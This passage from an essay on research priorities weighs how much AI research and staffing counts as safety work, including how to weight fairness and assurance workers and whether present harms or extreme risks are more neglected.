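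The broad definition strengthens the claim that little AI research is about safety, because the share is small even with bias research included. If half of ETO's articles were about ethics, probably an overestimate given ETO's exclusions, the rest would still be 1% of AI research. But the range can't be used as an estimate of research on extreme risks, though readers may take it for one because of the paper's title.

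Bengio, Hinton and colleagues want companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Their list of research needs includes reducing bias, and they say that addressing present harms and anticipating future ones is "not a question of either/or". Because their target is broad, a percentage based on a broad definition of safety fits it better than a narrow one, although publications are a rough substitute for budgets.

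A small share also doesn't show that safety research is neglected under the logarithmic model, where the value of more work depends on the amount already done. If safety research and all AI research both doubled, the share would stay at 2%, but the value of another safety paper would halve. The share is more useful for judging whether safety is keeping up with capabilities, though it is still imprecise, because the denominator includes papers that do little to make AI more powerful, such as one that uses AI to predict crop yields.

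The range is also becoming outdated, at least for the leading conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found that 8.3% of papers accepted at two of them in 2026 were about safety, not counting fairness and explainability, which it classed separately. It argues that people trying to help the field should now focus more on the quality and relevance of research than on the number of papers. It still found large gaps, with only two papers on AI welfare in eight years.

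### Disputes over the weights

Critics can fairly say that weighted totals only shift the disagreement from whether fairness researchers belong in the field to whether they count for 0.1% or 20%. The replies to Leech support this, since they range from a 10% loss to a 98% loss, a 45-fold difference in a group's contribution.

A weight is still easier to argue about than a yes-or-no boundary, because its effect on the total is visible. Two analysts who disagree about whether to weight assurance workers at 0.1% or 1% can stop arguing, because the total changes by only about 10%. If one says 1% and the other 20%, the disagreement matters, and they know which evidence to look for. This only works if whoever reports the total also publishes the unweighted headcounts, says who chose each weight, and gives the weight at which the conclusion would change.

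Stated aims are an easy but poor source of weights. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a post urging more advocacy, reports that less than 1% of 1,534 written submissions to the UN Global Dialogue on AI explicitly mentioned existential risk, and only one mentioned "takeover". That suggests most of the wider AI policy community isn't deliberately working on extreme risks. Its work may still be relevant, because a submission asking for independent tests of AI systems could help reduce those risks without mentioning extinction.

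### Methods that transfer

Some fairness work may produce methods that also help against extreme risks. For example, a technique for detecting whether a model secretly relies on race might be adapted to detect whether it is hiding something else. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues say that present and emerging risks often share mechanisms and solutions, and Leech's whole estimate depends on some such transfer.

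How much work transfers to AI safety probably varies more within each community than between them. One commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, who deploys AI models in hospital radiology clinics, had to build further models to catch unusual scans and images of the wrong body part. He thought companies everywhere had strong commercial reasons to solve such problems. But he believed that over 90% of explainability research had very little value for understanding how models work, because it mostly aimed to increase users' trust. These are one practitioner's impressions, but they are a reason to assign weights by topic instead of giving all ethics researchers the same weight.

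Routine work should get a lower weight than research. A researcher who invented a hiring-bias test might get a weight of 10%, while an auditor who runs it for forty employers might get close to zero. Most of the 12,000 people in British AI assurance presumably deliver services rather than invent methods, so even an average weight of 1% could be too high.

Transfer can also make additional safety researchers more valuable. The 1/N model doesn't allow for this because it treats people as substitutes who compete for the same easy problems. Companies that already employ auditors who know how to test models and stop a release may start using a new test for deception much sooner. A commenter on Leech's post made a similar point about subfields, saying that neglecting one does much more damage when both are necessary than when another can replace it. A total should therefore separate people who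 work on the same problem from those who supply tools for it or put its results into practice.

### The neglect of present harms

People who work on bias or privacy can object that all these weights measure relevance to a problem other people work on. An auditor who counts for 1% in a count of people working on extreme risks would count for 100% in one for hiring discrimination. A small weight doesn't indicate whether her work is important or whether enough people do it.

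The existing counts also don't settle which set of problems is more neglected. Suppose extreme risks and present harms are equally important, so that k is the same for both. The staff counts are 12,000 assurance workers and 1,100 safety workers, so by that measure one more person would be worth about 11 times as much in safety. But the grants expected in 2026 are about $100 million for ethics and $1.2 billion for safety, so by that measure one more dollar would be worth about 12 times as much in ethics.

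The results conflict because neither figure includes all the resources on either side, and because the two ethics figures describe different work. Companies pay for audits that a regulator or customer demands. They are much less likely to pay for research that might embarrass them or for help for people who want to challenge an automated decision, so grants have to cover more of that work. Work on present harms can therefore be well staffed where there is a market for it but neglected elsewhere. A report on whether present harms are neglected would need separate rows for commercial compliance and independent research, just as a report on extreme risks would need separate rows for interpretability and control.

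The boundary also affects claims of neglect within a narrow count. In *Is AI safety still neglected?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant described neglect as a spectrum and said AI safety had become much less neglected but was still more neglected than cancer research or climate change. The participant thought the neglected part was work on s-risks (futures with suffering on an enormous scale), because most existential-risk research concentrated on extinction.

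Access to data is in short supply, as are staff and money. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) looks at research on AI systems after their release, and argues that outside researchers need better data on how the systems behave in use. Existing monitoring software makes this increasingly practical, but researchers would probably also need legal protection from liability, or have to rely on partnerships between companies and the public sector. Hiring many more auditors would do little if companies kept the records to themselves, so a headcount of people working on present harms should include how many of them can see the data.
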